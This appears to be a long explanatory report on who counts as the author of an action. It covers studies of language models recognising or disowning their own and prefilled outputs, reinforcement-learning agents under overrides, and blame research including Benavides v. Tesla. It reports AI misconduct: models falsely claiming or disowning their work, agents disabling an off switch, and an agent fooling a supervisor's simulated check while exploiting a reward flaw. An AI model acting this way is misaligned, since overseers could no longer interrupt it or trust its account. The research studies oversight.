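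Those denials were correct every time, but they don't show that Opus 4.5 can recognise its own misconduct. The researchers had no control group, because they could not readily get the model to misbehave this badly by itself. Its denials would carry no information if it also disowned 88% of its own serious wrongdoing, but they would be strong evidence if it disowned only 5%. Nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth, although disclaimers matter most when the wrongdoing is serious.

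The researchers did have controls for a benign task, fixing software bugs. They had six models attempt 50 tasks each from a standard set, then showed each model its own attempts and those of other models. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to claim a run as their own if it had succeeded. In one example, Gemini claimed a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 instead disowned nearly every run, including most of its own successful ones.

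A success bias can be rational. If a model solves more bugs than most of the others in the test, a successful run is more likely than a failed one to be its own. But the bias makes the model's statements worse evidence in a dispute, because investigators mostly ask about failed runs, where the model would disown more of its own work.

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) reports that models rated an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared in their own turn than when a user presented it. So if the lawyer also asks the model whether the promise was reasonable, the answer may be more favourable merely because the promise appears in the model's own turn.

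The wording of the question also changed the results on the coding runs. The table gives each model's balanced accuracy, the average of how often it claimed its own runs and how often it disowned other models' runs. Guessing scores 50%.

| Wording of the question | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked whether it wrote the messages or someone inserted them | 80.0% | 54.3% | 71.0% | 41.0% | 56.9% |
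| No mention of insertion | 53.7% | 52.7% | 77.3% | 42.2% | 55.0% |
| Told about possible tampering and asked to reason | 52.2% | 78.0% | 81.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% |
| Given a detailed explanation of insertion | 76.7% | 86.3% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 46.2% |

No wording was best for every model. Compared with the first wording, asking for reasoning raised Opus 4.6's score by about 24 percentage points and lowered Opus 4.5's by about 28. With the detailed explanation, Opus 4.6 scored 86.3%, which is possible only if it claimed at least about 73% of its own runs. Its tendency to deny its own work must therefore depend on how the question is worded.

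Accuracy also depended on the kind of text. With the wording in the table's first row, GPT-5.2 did worse than guessing on coding runs but scored 74% on everyday chats, while Opus 4.5 scored 80% on coding runs but barely beat guessing on chats. A lawyer who finds that a model recognises its own code well therefore can't assume that it will recognise its own letters.

A model can correctly deny an action because of an accidental clue. Wang and colleagues' testing software had added tags, invisible to people reading the transcripts, to GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 sometimes cited these tags as its reason for answering "not me". Removing them shifted its answers on chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. The researchers conclude that such answers partly reflect superficial clues, and they recommend checking the raw text that the software sends to the model.

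### How much a denial should change an investigator's mind

To judge a denial, an investigator needs to know how often the model disowns text that someone forced on it and how often it disowns text it wrote itself. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, measured both for ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They gave each model 1,085 harmful requests, once normally and once with an opening inserted into its reply to push it towards complying. Afterwards they asked, "Did you mean to say that, or was it an accident?"

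The main results cover only the requests where the inserted opening changed whether the model refused. On average, the models claimed to have intended 25.3% of these forced outputs. Alibaba's Qwen3-14B was best at distinguishing forced outputs from its own. It disowned 87.3% of the forced outputs and 13.2% of its own.

Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 10% chance that somebody forced a particular output from Qwen3-14B. Out of 1,000 such outputs, we would expect the following numbers.

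| | Forced | The model's own | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model disowns the output | 87 | 119 | 206 |
| Model claims the output | 13 | 781 | 794 |

If the model disowns an output, the chance that somebody forced it is 87 out of 206, or about 42%. That is about four times the 10% chance before the denial, but the output is still more likely to be the model's own. If the model claims the output, the chance that it was forced falls to 13 out of 794, or 1.6%. Qwen3-14B catches most forced outputs, but its false denials outnumber its true ones because far more of the outputs are its own.

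The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. If the investigator had started with a 50% chance of forcing, perhaps because a disgruntled employee could edit the transcripts, the same denial would raise it to about 87%. A starting chance of 1% would rise only to about 6%. The investigator therefore has to find out who could have inserted text before giving much weight to the model's answer.

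The most important reason not to apply these rates to a real dispute is that they compare different kinds of text. On most of these requests, the forced output was harmful and the model's own output was a refusal. The 13.2% therefore mainly measures how often Qwen3-14B disowned a refusal. In a dispute over a harmful output, the investigator needs to know how often the model disowns harmful text that it did write, and that rate could be much higher. If it were 60%, the denial in our example would raise the chance of forcing from 10% to only 14%.

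Nguyen and colleagues' other results strengthen this worry. When they inserted a harmless opening unrelated to the request, Qwen3-14B claimed the outputs as its own about as often as when nobody had inserted anything. Its denials seem to depend on the text being harmful, so the lawyer could learn almost nothing from them about a harmless promise to pay £5,000. Google's Gemma models did respond differently to harmless insertions, so investigators can't assume all models share this weakness.

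The models' explanations for their denials also suggest that they were reacting to harm. Meta's Llama models cited their policies or ethical guidelines in about half of their denials, and Gemma models described a failure of their safety protocols about as often. In six models, the researchers then disabled an internal pattern associated with refusing harmful requests, and the models almost entirely stopped distinguishing forced outputs from their own. Disabling a randomly chosen pattern also reduced this distinction in some models, so refusal is probably not the whole explanation.

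The wording of the question also affected the answer. When the researchers asked Qwen3-14B, "Did anyone tamper with your response?", it almost always denied tampering, whether or not they had inserted anything. An operator who wanted the model to deny authorship could therefore ask whether it meant to write the text, while the pedestrian's lawyer could ask the same model about tampering and get an answer suggesting that it did write the text. At the very least, each side should have to disclose every wording it tried.

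A model that disowns most forced outputs may still be bad at recognising them, because it may disown its own outputs just as often. The smallest models in the study, with 3 or 4 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted in training), disowned forced outputs about as often as their own, or less often. Anyone who relies on a model's denials therefore also needs to know how often it wrongly disowns its own text, measured with the same question and similar material.

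The most recent models in these experiments were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. Their makers have since released successors, which may do better or worse. Lindsey found that the most capable models did best, which is some reason to expect improvement. But Opus 4.6, the newest Claude model that Wang and colleagues tested, disowned most of its own successful coding runs.

Developers could also train models to answer more accurately. Nguyen and colleagues found that training made all six of the models with 8 to 32 billion parameters better at separating forced outputs from their own when asked whether the output was intended, but not when asked about tampering. More seriously, the training made most of the models more likely to go along with a harmful opening, so a developer who used it might see more misconduct even if the model's denials became more accurate.

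Nguyen and colleagues recommend that an independent system screen a model's outputs wherever they could be harmful. Screening might stop a harmful output from reaching anyone, but it would not show who wrote the £5,000 promise. To find that out, the lawyer should ask the company that ran the model for its record of the text it received and the model's reply. If the promise first appears in the text the company received, a person could have supplied it, or the software could have sent back an earlier reply. The lawyer would then have to check whether the model generated the same words in an earlier exchange.

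## Deciding whether a learning agent should count overridden actions as its own

A record of which controller produced an action is useful in training as well as in disputes, because many machines learn from the results of their actions. If an override replaces an agent's action during training, the trainer has to decide whether the agent should learn as if its own choice had gone ahead or learn from what happened, including the override.

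Suppose the delivery robot's planner learns by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward in total. The agent's *policy* is the rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every situation. Many algorithms also keep a table of estimates, *Q*(*s*, *a*), of the total reward that follows from taking action *a* in situation *s*. A collision might carry a reward of −100. If the safety process swerves into someone, the trainer has to decide whether that −100 should lower the planner's estimate for entering the passage too fast.

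### What the agent selects and what the machine does

The standard model of reinforcement learning, the Markov Decision Process, assumes that the machine always carries out the action the agent selects. Langlois and Everitt drop that assumption in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). Their Modified-Action Markov Decision Process adds a function, *P*<sub>A</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), which gives the probability that the machine carries out action *a* in situation *s* when the agent's policy is π. They call π the *virtual policy* and the machine's resulting behaviour the *empirical policy*. The two are the same unless something interferes.

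The function can represent a supervisor's intervention, a fixed safety limit, a faulty motor or damage the agent has done to itself. Because it takes the whole policy as an input, it can even represent a supervisor who tests the agent in simulation before letting it act.

Langlois and Everitt then work out what some familiar algorithms learn in this setting. Three of them make the same kind of update after each step:

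*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← (1 − α) *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α (*r* + γ*N*).

Here *a* is the action the machine carried out, even if the agent selected a different one, and *r* is the reward. The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and the discount factor γ sets the weight given to later rewards. *N* is the estimated value of the next situation, *s*′, and the algorithms differ only in how they calculate *N*.

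| Algorithm | How it calculates *N* | Effect of overrides |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The highest *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for any action *a*′ | Ignores them |
| Virtual Sarsa | *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for an action drawn from the agent's own policy | Ignores them |
| Empirical Sarsa | *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) for the action the machine carries out next | Adapts to later ones |

All three credit the immediate result of an override to the action the machine carried out. But Q-learning and virtual Sarsa calculate *N* as if the agent's next choice will be carried out. Langlois and Everitt prove that both learn the policy that would be best if nobody modified the agent's actions, provided the machine keeps carrying out every action in every situation often enough to learn from it.

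Empirical Sarsa accounts for overrides at later steps but not for an override of the current action. It may also never settle on a policy. In one of Langlois and Everitt's examples, the override applies only if the agent always chooses a certain action. That action looks best only until the agent always chooses it, so no policy satisfies the algorithm's rule.

### A short route and a long route

Suppose the robot reaches a junction with two routes to a customer. It earns 7 for delivering by the long route and 10 for delivering by the short one. But the short route passes a gate, where half the time a remote supervisor replaces the planner's command to continue with a command to stop, and the robot earns nothing. There is no discounting (γ = 1).

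At the gate, all three algorithms learn that continuing is worth 10 and stopping is worth 0. They differ in which value they pass back to the junction. Q-learning uses the higher value, so it values the short route at 10 and chooses it. Virtual Sarsa does the same, because the planner's own policy at the gate is to continue. Empirical Sarsa uses the value of whichever command the robot carried out. These values average (10 + 0)/2 = 5, so it chooses the long route.

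While the supervisor is present, the Q-learning planner earns 5 per delivery on average and the empirical Sarsa planner earns 7. If the supervisor leaves after training and the planners learn nothing more, the Q-learning planner earns 10 and the empirical Sarsa planner still earns 7. Empirical Sarsa chooses the long route whenever the supervisor stops the robot more than 30% of the time.

The result depends on the override coming after the choice of route. If the supervisor instead intervened at the junction, replacing "take the short route" with "wait", the zero would count towards waiting, and the estimate for the short route would change only when the robot took it. Empirical Sarsa would then also value the short route at 10 and keep choosing it.

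### Safe interruptibility

This work addresses the concern that an agent might learn to resist supervision. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that earns a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes inside a warehouse and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a human has to shut the robot down outside and carry it in. The robot may learn to stay inside, although carrying boxes is the more important job and the robot did nothing wrong by going out.

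Roughly, Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions during training do not stop its own policy from becoming as good as the best policy for a world without interruptions. They proved that Q-learning has this property and that ordinary Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call empirical Sarsa, does not. They also proved it for a variant called Safe Sarsa, which calculates *N* from the agent's own policy, as virtual Sarsa does. The proofs assume a limit on how often interruptions happen early on, because an agent that never gets past the gate cannot learn what lies beyond it.

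Orseau and Armstrong explained the difference by whether an algorithm is on-policy or off-policy. An *on-policy* algorithm, such as Sarsa, learns the value of the policy it is following, while an *off-policy* algorithm, such as Q-learning, can learn the value of a different one. Langlois and Everitt show that this distinction does not predict how an algorithm responds to overrides. They class virtual Sarsa as on-policy, yet it ends up behaving like Q-learning. Evolution strategies, which try out whole policies and favour those that receive the most reward, are also on-policy, but they adapt even to overrides of the current action, which empirical Sarsa ignores.

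Virtual Sarsa could be called off-policy, because it learns about the policy the agent selects while the machine follows another. The distinction between on-policy and off-policy algorithms would then explain why the two kinds of Sarsa differ, but not why empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies differ. A trainer learns more by checking what the algorithm assumes about the next action.

Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve when several agents learn together. In *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, El Mhamdi, Hendrikx and colleagues (2017) found conditions that are sufficient for it when agents learn about joint actions, but not when they learn independently. An independent learner treats the other agents as part of its surroundings, so interrupting one robot can change what another learns. If the agents can detect interruptions, removing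 some of their observations solves the problem. The removal has to be selective, since Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply deleting interrupted episodes is likely to introduce its own bias.

### What the algorithms did in tests

Langlois and Everitt tested the algorithms in a small environment with a flawed reward. The agent chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and in each it can either complete the task properly or exploit a flaw that gives 1 more reward. Proper completion earns a reward of 0 in the simulation and 2 in reality. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, with a penalty of 3. In 10% of cases, the environment gives the agent the task it did not choose.

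Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The average rewards below follow from the rules of the environment.

| Policy | Task it chooses | Does the supervisor abort the real task? | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Real | Yes | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Yes, when it gets the real task | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | No | 2.7 |
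| Honest completion, for comparison | Real | No | 1.8 |

The evolution strategy scored highest because it learned a policy that passed the supervisor's check and still exploited the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa may be preferable despite their poor scores, because the supervisor can tell from their repeated failures that something is wrong with the reward.

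Two more environments, adapted from work by Leike and colleagues, show both sides of the trade-off. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to a goal unless the agent first disables an off switch. In the other, the agent can get a small reward by drinking whisky, after which random actions replace its own 90% of the time. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Virtual Sarsa's result on the switch is less certain because some of its runs alternated between disabling the switch and leaving it alone. Langlois and Everitt attribute this to the fixed learning rate they used in that environment.

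### Whether the agent should ignore overrides

The main argument for ignoring overrides is that doing so removes the agent's incentive to avoid them. It also keeps the agent from learning to rely on, or work around, a supervisor who will be there only during training. Ignoring overrides suits the warehouse robot, since the rain has no bearing on whether carrying boxes is worthwhile.

But an override often tells the planner something about the task. Suppose entering the passage at 1.5 metres per second saves time worth a reward of 2, but on one trip in ten the safety process then swerves into somebody, for a penalty of 100. Keeping to the limit gives a reward of 0. Empirical Sarsa values speeding at 2 − 10 = −8, so the planner learns to slow down. Q-learning assigns the penalty to the swerve. If the planner has learned that braking is harmless, Q-learning values the moment of takeover as if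 the robot were about to brake. It therefore values speeding at 2, and the planner keeps speeding.

The update rules determine which actions an agent will prefer, and they are not judgements about responsibility. Saying that the Q-learning planner disclaims the collision while the other accepts its part in it is only an analogy, and Langlois and Everitt do not draw it. The operator could hardly defend itself by pointing out that its planner's algorithm had assigned the penalty to the swerve, since the operator or its supplier chose the algorithm.

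An agent will also generally perform worse if it ignores what it knows about how others may change its decisions, according to *Discovering Agents* (2022), which redraws the modified-action model as a causal graph. Planned interruptions are another difficulty. If someone shuts the robot down at 2 a.m. every night, it should finish or secure its work beforehand, and Orseau and Armstrong accept that such cases may need a completely different solution.

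Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has written a correct reward function. If so, the reward covers everything that matters, and the agent has less need to learn from interventions. If the reward leaves something out, the supervisor's interventions may be the only sign of it, and an agent that ignores them will keep attempting the actions the supervisor stops.

A trainer can treat different kinds of override differently. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would learn to avoid the whisky if the trainer recorded the action the agent selected instead of the random one that replaced it. The algorithm would then treat the whisky's effect as a fact about the world. The robot's trainer could likewise record the selected action when a damaged motor changes it, while recording a supervisor's stops as modifications for the planner to ignore. This works only if the modification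 depends on what the agent selects in the current situation, so it would not work for a supervisor who inspects the whole policy.

This seems the best general approach, but it does not resolve the hard case. The safety process supervises the planner, which should not learn to evade it, but the swerves are also a real consequence of the planner's speed. If the reward included a penalty for exceeding the speed limit, the planner could learn to slow down without learning anything about the safety process.

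### Penalising the rejected action

Trainers can also record a result for the action the agent proposed. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) describes two ways to do this when a *shield*, a program that replaces unsafe actions before the machine carries them out, overrides the agent. The agent can assign its rejected action either a penalty or the reward that the replacement earned. If it assigns the replacement's reward, it may learn to propose unsafe actions freely, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. In both cases the shield has to stay on after training, since even penalties do not guarantee a safe final policy.

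The method in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) records two entries for each override: the rejected action with a large penalty, and the replacement action with its actual result. There is some evidence that penalties help. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) compared methods on two simulated balancing tasks, a pendulum and a quadrotor, and found that penalizing the agent each time the safety check intervened improved training.

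In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, agents trained with a shield performed worse after it was removed than an agent trained without one, even when each blocked action carried a penalty of 100. The paper suggests that the shielded agents were penalized for actions that might lead to an accident later, which made it harder to learn what the danger was. Penalizing every override also restores the incentive to avoid overrides. That does little harm if the agent can avoid them only by proposing safer actions, but it may have other ways to avoid a human supervisor.

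### Telling the agent who acted

Policy-gradient methods adjust the probabilities of an agent's actions directly. According to *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control* (2026), in these methods an override blocks the update, so the agent learns nothing about its own choice at that step. A common remedy is to train the agent to imitate the action that replaced its own.

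*Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) instead leaves these steps out of a simulated drone's policy update, on the grounds that the drone should not get credit for actions it did not carry out. A separate value estimator still learns from the whole flight. The drone still takes overrides into account, because its earlier choices receive credit or blame for the rewards that came afterwards. On the delivery robot's two routes, such an agent would earn an average of 5 on the short route and so would learn to take the long one.

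Conrad and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens after the drone regains control. Their standard drone could remember its recent flight, including the actions it had carried out, but not who had selected them. They compared flights with an override to otherwise identical flights without one. In 15% of the pairs, the standard drone collided after regaining control but did not collide in the flight without an override. The rate was between 4% and 6% for three redesigned versions, which also received the action they had last proposed and a signal showing whether a supervisor had replaced it. Wiping the standard drone's memory after the override made collisions more frequent, because it also erased useful information about the traffic.

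These were mostly two-dimensional simulations, though the redesigned drones also did better in a small trial with one human operator. The overrides in training came at random times, so the drones could not learn to prevent them. The results are good evidence that an agent flies better if it can distinguish its own actions from overrides, but they don't show whether it would use that ability to avoid being overridden.

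## Dividing blame among the controllers

A trainer can choose whether a planner learns from the penalty for a swerve. After a real accident, a jury or an insurer has to decide how much of the cost each party will pay, and everyone who hears about the accident judges for themselves who is to blame. Degree-of-responsibility scores and legal tests can show that several parties are responsible without giving anyone's share. The shares therefore depend heavily on how people judge blame without a formula, and psychologists have found some patterns in those judgements.

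### Blaming a driver and a car

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad, Levine and colleagues asked people in the United States about imaginary cars with two drivers. The primary driver drove, while the secondary driver watched and was supposed to correct mistakes. Each could be a human or a machine. In every story the car killed a pedestrian. In a *bad intervention*, the primary driver kept to a safe course, but the secondary driver swerved into the pedestrian. In a *missed intervention*, the primary driver kept going towards the pedestrian and the secondary driver did nothing.

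Participants rated each driver on 100-point scales for how blameworthy it was and how much it had caused the death. The researchers analysed the two ratings together as blame. Some participants rated the company that made the car instead of the car, and the researchers counted these as ratings of the machine.

The first study had 786 participants. After a bad intervention, they gave the driver who swerved about 64 points more than the driver who had done nothing wrong, and it made little difference whether the driver who swerved was a human or a machine. After a missed intervention, when both drivers were at fault, they gave humans about 17 points more than machines. A machine with a human partner received 57 points as primary driver and 53 as secondary driver. With a machine partner, it received 68 in either role. In a second study, a machine that drove alone received 76.

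The difference between 57 and 68 is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. In the car with two machine drivers, the same company could be responsible for both mistakes, which is a good reason to blame it more. The gap between a human and a machine in the same car is stronger evidence, because it appeared whichever was the primary driver. If Porter and colleagues are right that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, people should blame a human driver more than a car. But that doesn't excuse the car's maker, which participants rated similarly to the car.

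Later studies found smaller gaps. The table shows how much more blame participants gave the human after a missed intervention.

| Study | What participants read | Participants analysed | Extra points for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Short descriptions of a crash | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | Short descriptions of a crash | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3 | Dilemmas in which either one or five pedestrians would die | 389 | 3.6 |
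| 4 | Realistic newspaper articles | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5 | Realistic newspaper articles, with a nationally representative sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

The fifth study repeated the fourth with a sample much more like a jury pool, and the gap fell by three-quarters, to 2.6 points out of 100. The gap was still statistically reliable, and 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more, but a difference that small would seldom decide a case. Awad and colleagues argue that juries would go too easy on manufacturers, so the government may need to set safety standards for these cars. Their fifth study supports that argument much less than their first does.

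The dilemma result is also fragile. The 2018 preprint, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, analysed 586 participants in the same study and reported that it made no difference whether the driver was a human or a machine. The published version used a simpler statistical model and left out the people who had rated the car's programmer, which probably explains its smaller sample. The preprint does help rule out one explanation for the larger gaps, that participants excused the machine as the worse driver, because they rated the human and the machine as equally competent.

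The delivery robot's accident fits neither kind of story, because its primary controller was speeding, its secondary controller then intervened badly, and both were machines. The studies are more useful for predicting what would happen if the operating company added a human. In the first study, a machine that had failed to prevent a death received 11 to 15 points less blame when it shared control with a person. A company might therefore reduce the blame on its robots by paying somebody to watch them, even if that person could rarely do anything useful.

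### Blame for the nearest operator

The Uber safety driver had a similar role. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi (2026) explain in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* that Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for operators who take the blame despite having little control.

Yamazoe and Yamaguchi questioned 34 staff at a fire station in Himeji, Japan, about ambulances that would drive themselves without help from anyone on board. Although the crew might be treating a patient at the time of a crash, 21 of the 34 said the crew would be most responsible for a crash in ordinary driving. Eight chose the system or its manufacturer, and five chose the fire department. For emergency driving, 19 chose the crew. The 18 who chose the crew both times gave it about 85% of the responsibility on average.

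These people would take the blame themselves, so they were not shifting it onto somebody else. They may have been expressing role-responsibility, in this case a professional duty to look after the vehicle and everyone in it. The survey did not ask about legal liability. One participant said they would refuse to use automated driving if the driver could be held responsible for a crash while the system was driving. The sample is too small to show how common either attitude is.

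Yamazoe and Yamaguchi also review earlier studies. In one, people held humans less responsible as the level of automation rose. In another, people held manufacturers and the government more responsible when an automated vehicle caused a crash than when a human driver did. But some people still blamed the occupants of fully automated cars, partly because they expected the occupants to foresee harm.

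### How responsible the operators feel

An operator's own sense of responsibility can also be a poor guide. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people oversaw a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten rounds, the drone met a difficulty, such as bad weather, and the overseer had up to seven seconds to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out two, four or five of them. In the first nine rounds, the correct action was always among those left, so participants with only one option made the best decisions. They were also the quickest. In the tenth round, every action led to a crash.

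Participants with one option felt less responsible for the final crash than those with two, four or six, although no option could have prevented it. Having six options instead of two made no significant difference. Being able to choose apparently made people feel more responsible. But participants with more options also made more mistakes in earlier rounds, and part of the difference may be due to their having those mistakes in mind.

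The results support the paper abstract's claim that participants' ratings of the developer stayed the same across the groups, but not its claim that their ratings of the AI did. Participants with one option rated the AI significantly differently from those with six. The experiment therefore doesn't show that an overseer's sense of responsibility can shrink without affecting how they judge the machine.

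Faas and colleagues warn that designers might be tempted to give operators "pseudo-choices". A second button that does nothing useful could make an operator feel responsible for a decision the machine had in effect already made. It would also make the choice look real to an investigator, who would see in the log that the operator had two options and picked one.

How often someone intervened may not show how responsible they felt either. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested 24 drivers in a simulator with two kinds of partial automation. In *haptic shared control*, the driver and the automation turned the steering wheel together, so their efforts added up. In *traded control*, the automation gave way when the driver steered firmly enough and began to take over again about a second after the driver relaxed. In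 every automated trial, the system steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent a collision.

The researchers expected drivers who took over more often to feel more responsible, but they found no evidence of this. They also found no evidence that drivers felt more responsible when they departed further from the automation's intended path. In written answers afterwards, one driver reported feeling less responsible under shared control when the wheel forced a manoeuvre. Another reported feeling less responsible under traded control because they were disengaged from the wheel. George and colleagues treat their findings as preliminary because all the participants were aged 23 to 36 and came from one university's community.

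An operator who says "I felt I had no choice" may be honest and still wrong about what she could have prevented. An operator who feels guilty may also be wrong, like the people who had several useless options. In either case, investigators should check what her controls could have done.

### A jury's division in *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit an SUV parked on the shoulder. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22 and standing beside the SUV, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible in August 2025, which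 leaves 67% for McGee.

The jury awarded compensatory damages of $19.5 million to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These and $200 million in punitive damages make up the $243 million verdict. The compensatory sums appear to be only Tesla's share, because the verdict includes them in full. If so, the jury must have valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

Tesla's supporters argue that the driver was in charge. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which it filed with three other business groups, points out that McGee was steering with one hand and pressing the accelerator. In the brief's view he had overridden the car's safety features. The plaintiffs' case went further back, to the car's design. They said that Tesla should have included three features:

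- a restriction that would have stopped Autopilot from working on that road
- a camera to check that the driver was paying attention
- automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane

The first two could have made a difference before McGee reached the intersection, so his control of the car at impact doesn't answer them well. The Chamber replies in its brief that nobody had identified a car from 2019 that would have prevented this crash, and that the standard under Florida law is what was technically possible when the product was made. It adds that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for things that are not there and be hit from behind. This is a fair objection to the automatic braking, but it gives little reason not to restrict where Autopilot works.

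The jury gave the human about twice the company's share of the blame, which resembles the pattern in Awad and colleagues' first study. But McGee was speeding up while looking for his phone, so the jury may simply have judged correctly that he was more at fault. The $243 million verdict is hard to reconcile with the prediction that juries would be lenient with manufacturers, although one case can't refute it.

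Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) objects to the punitive award because the jury found the driver primarily responsible. This is a weak objection by itself. The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault relative to McGee's, while punitive damages depend on how badly Tesla behaved. A company could behave appallingly and still receive the smaller share of fault because the driver behaved even worse. If the foundation's other argument is correct, and Tesla did nothing reprehensible, the award would fail whatever Tesla's share.

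Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to reverse the judgment or, failing that, to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. The limit would be about $128 million on the present figures.

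The plaintiffs replied in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November Tesla was still urging the court to vacate the verdict, arguing that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

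### When every party disclaims

The *Benavides* jury could point to something each party had done wrong. Suppose instead that the robot's planner had learned its speeds from data in a way its engineers could not have predicted, that the supplier had tested the safety process thoroughly, and that the operator had followed both firms' instructions. Each party could then truthfully say that it had neither controlled nor foreseen what happened. Many scholars fear that AI will produce *responsibility gaps* like this, in which nobody is morally responsible for the harm someone suffers.

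A responsibility gap is the opposite of a moral crumple zone, but it may lead to one, because people who feel that somebody must be at fault may blame whoever was nearest.

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* (2024) that AI creates an abundance of responsible parties rather than a responsibility gap. By responsibility he means *answerability*, which is being open to a demand to explain and justify what one did. In his view, a person is answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, when they caused it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm. Williams's lorry driver, who ran over a child, is answerable to the child's parents because he caused the death and all drivers have an obligation to avoid accidents. He may only need to tell the parents that he did his best and failed, but it would be disrespectful to tell them that the death had nothing to do with him.

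Kiener imagines an automated car whose software, written by Carol, speeds up when the road looks clear but sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. The owner, Dan, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres that grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the software speeds up, the tyres slip and the car crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash without the other. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are both answerable for the whole crash, and so is anyone else who contributed and had an obligation to guard against it, such as a tester or a regulator.

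He relies on the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's distinction between being fully responsible and being solely responsible. Zimmerman denies that responsibility is like a pie, in which each extra person leaves a smaller slice for the others. A second wrongdoer doesn't excuse the first, and so gives no reason to hold the first less responsible.

The philosopher Sara Bernstein instead holds that people are responsible only in proportion to what they cause. Kiener objects that this confuses causing part of an outcome with being one cause of the whole outcome. If two assassins each fire a bullet and it takes both to kill the victim, each is a cause of the whole death, not of half of it.

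Kiener accepts that someone's causal contribution can affect how strongly they are obliged to answer, but that contribution is hard to measure. If causing something means transferring energy to it, an assassin whose bullet would have killed by itself contributes more than one whose bullet needed help. If it means passing the but-for test, the ranking reverses, because only the bullet that needed help passes.

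Not everyone connected with an accident is answerable on this account. A backup that never acted did not cause the harm, so if the planner had scheduled a swerve but the safety process acted first, the planner's engineers would not have to answer for the swerve. The pedestrian helped cause the collision by being in the passage, but presumably had no obligation to guard against being hit by a robot.

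Kiener closes the gap partly by requiring that someone be answerable, rather than that someone deserve blame. The fear was that nobody would have enough control or foresight to deserve blame, and the parties he holds answerable may not deserve any. The injured pedestrian could receive sincere explanations from a dozen people and still have nobody to blame. But under Kiener's account, the supplier may not dismiss the swerve as none of its business, though it may say that it took every reasonable precaution.

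### Splitting the bill

Blame can multiply as Zimmerman describes because it is not a fixed amount. In Awad and colleagues' national sample, the human and the machine each received average ratings between about 66 and 70 out of 100, for a total above 130. This makes sense if both drivers were seriously at fault. Yamazoe and Yamaguchi instead asked for a share of a fixed total, so respondents could not answer that two parties were each fully responsible.

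Compensation does have a fixed total. Suppose the pedestrian injured by the robot lost £90,000 as a result. If the operator and the supplier each paid the full amount, the pedestrian would receive twice the loss. Full compensation is £90,000 in total, so if one firm pays less, either another firm pays more or the pedestrian bears the difference.

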